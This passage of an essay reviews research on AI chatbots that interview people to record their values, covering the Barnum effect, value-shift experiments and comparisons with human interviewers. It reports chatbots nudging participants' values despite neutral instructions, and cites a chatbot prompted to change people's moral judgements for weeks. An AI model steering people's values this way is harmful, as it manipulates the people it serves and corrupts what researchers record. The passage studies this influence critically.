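He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up his own answer because the explanation was fluent. The same doubt applies to the woman who accepted a card about loyalty and blessing. A model that writes well can suggest a value that someone would never have mentioned but is happy to accept, and that value is then recorded in the data as hers.

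We can't tell much from the 89.1% of people who felt well represented, because we don't know how many would have accepted the wrong card. Many might have, because the cards describe values in warm, general terms. People tend to accept vague descriptions, such as horoscopes, as uniquely true of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum or Forer effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports a similar effect with AI, in which people judged fictitious predictions to be more valid and more personal when the predictions were positive.

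When Klingefjord and colleagues asked participants about the merged cards, most of which came from other people's interviews, 95% said the card represented them well. The rules for merging were strict, so the cards may really have matched. But the result would be the same if people accepted almost any sensible card.

Yun and colleagues made a comparison of this kind by having a model answer questions about wealth, community and more personal subjects in four ways: as the participant, based on her chats; as the participant, based on her questionnaire; as someone with random values; and as her opposite. Participants rated how much each answer was like them without knowing which was which. On a scale from 0% ("not like me at all") to 100% ("very much like me"), the version based on chats scored 77% and the random one 51%. A persona that knew nothing about the participant therefore scored about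 two-thirds as high as the one based on her chats. The opposite persona scored 35%, so people do reject descriptions that are clearly wrong.

Researchers could test values cards by showing each person three unlabelled cards: her own, one from somebody else who discussed the same question, and one that the model wrote from her first message alone. If she rated all three about equally, the interview would have added nothing she could recognise. If she preferred her own card, it would fit her, but the interview might still have changed her values, since she would also recognise a value that the chatbot had just talked her into. To test for that, researchers could randomly assign people to chatbots with different instructions, or to 15 minutes of writing alone, and compare the resulting cards.

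No published study seems to have done either test with values cards. The closest is an experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), which gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas, one at a time. After each, participants wrote advice for the person facing it and completed a third of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the other 50 read a fixed text the researchers had produced with the same three models. The chatbots had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any value.

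Even so, the people who chatted shifted towards personal values and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than those who read the text, a small to medium effect. By the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the difference had disappeared. The shift came mostly from values such as power and achievement, the same ones that Poole and Jahanbakhsh found hardest to bring out in a model's answers. A model's usual answers are therefore a poor guide to how it will influence the person it is talking to.

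Chatting took about four minutes longer than reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the effect. Participants were also discussing a stranger's problem, not answering questions about themselves. But the effect was present at the end of the chat, which is a concern for anyone who records a person's values at that point.

People's opinions of the chatbot didn't reveal who had shifted. Seven ratings, including trust and likeability, together accounted for 7.5% of the variation, which could be chance. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a chatbot prompted to change people's moral judgements did so for two weeks, although participants found it about as convincing as a neutral one. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* rated the AI interviewer as impartial, but such ratings can't show that it was impartial.

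### Human interviewers influence people too

Defenders of these methods can reply that no interviewer is neutral. Reynolds and Gutman's interviewers invented facts about themselves to get people talking, and Gregory and colleagues wanted researchers to act as architects of people's values. If people partly construct their values in conversation, every interviewer influences those values, so the fair comparison is between a model and a human interviewer.

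Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either a trained person or a small open model. Both kinds of interviewer used the same guide, and the topic was asking for help with studies, not values. The model asked more than twice as many questions and obtained about 65% more text. The researchers found no difference in how specific the answers were, but the study was too small to rule out a fairly large one. They did not test whether either kind of interviewer led students toward particular answers.

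Yun and colleagues reject the comparison between models and people. They argue that we evolved to detect human motives such as status and affection, and that people have reputations to lose, while a model's objectives are hidden in its training. This is a reasonable worry about a companion app that profits from long conversations, but it is less convincing for a research interview, where respondents usually know very little about a human interviewer's motives either.

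A better reason to treat models differently from human interviewers is that one model can interview everybody. Fifty human interviewers have different habits, so some of their influence cancels out when researchers combine the results. A model's influence may not cancel out, and switching to another company's model may not help. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, all three models moved people in nearly the same direction. Each model's replies to different people also resembled one another far more than those people's messages did. If a model pushed a million people slightly in the same direction, researchers could mistake its influence for what the public already thought.

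But this uniformity also makes a model's influence easier to study. Researchers can save full transcripts of its interviews, change one instruction and repeat the study with new participants, which is hardly possible with a human interviewer. Guven and colleagues ran their model on their own computers partly so that others could use the same interviewer. Klingefjord and colleagues have published their prompts, so someone could repeat the abortion interviews with a chatbot instructed to write cards using only words the participant has already used.
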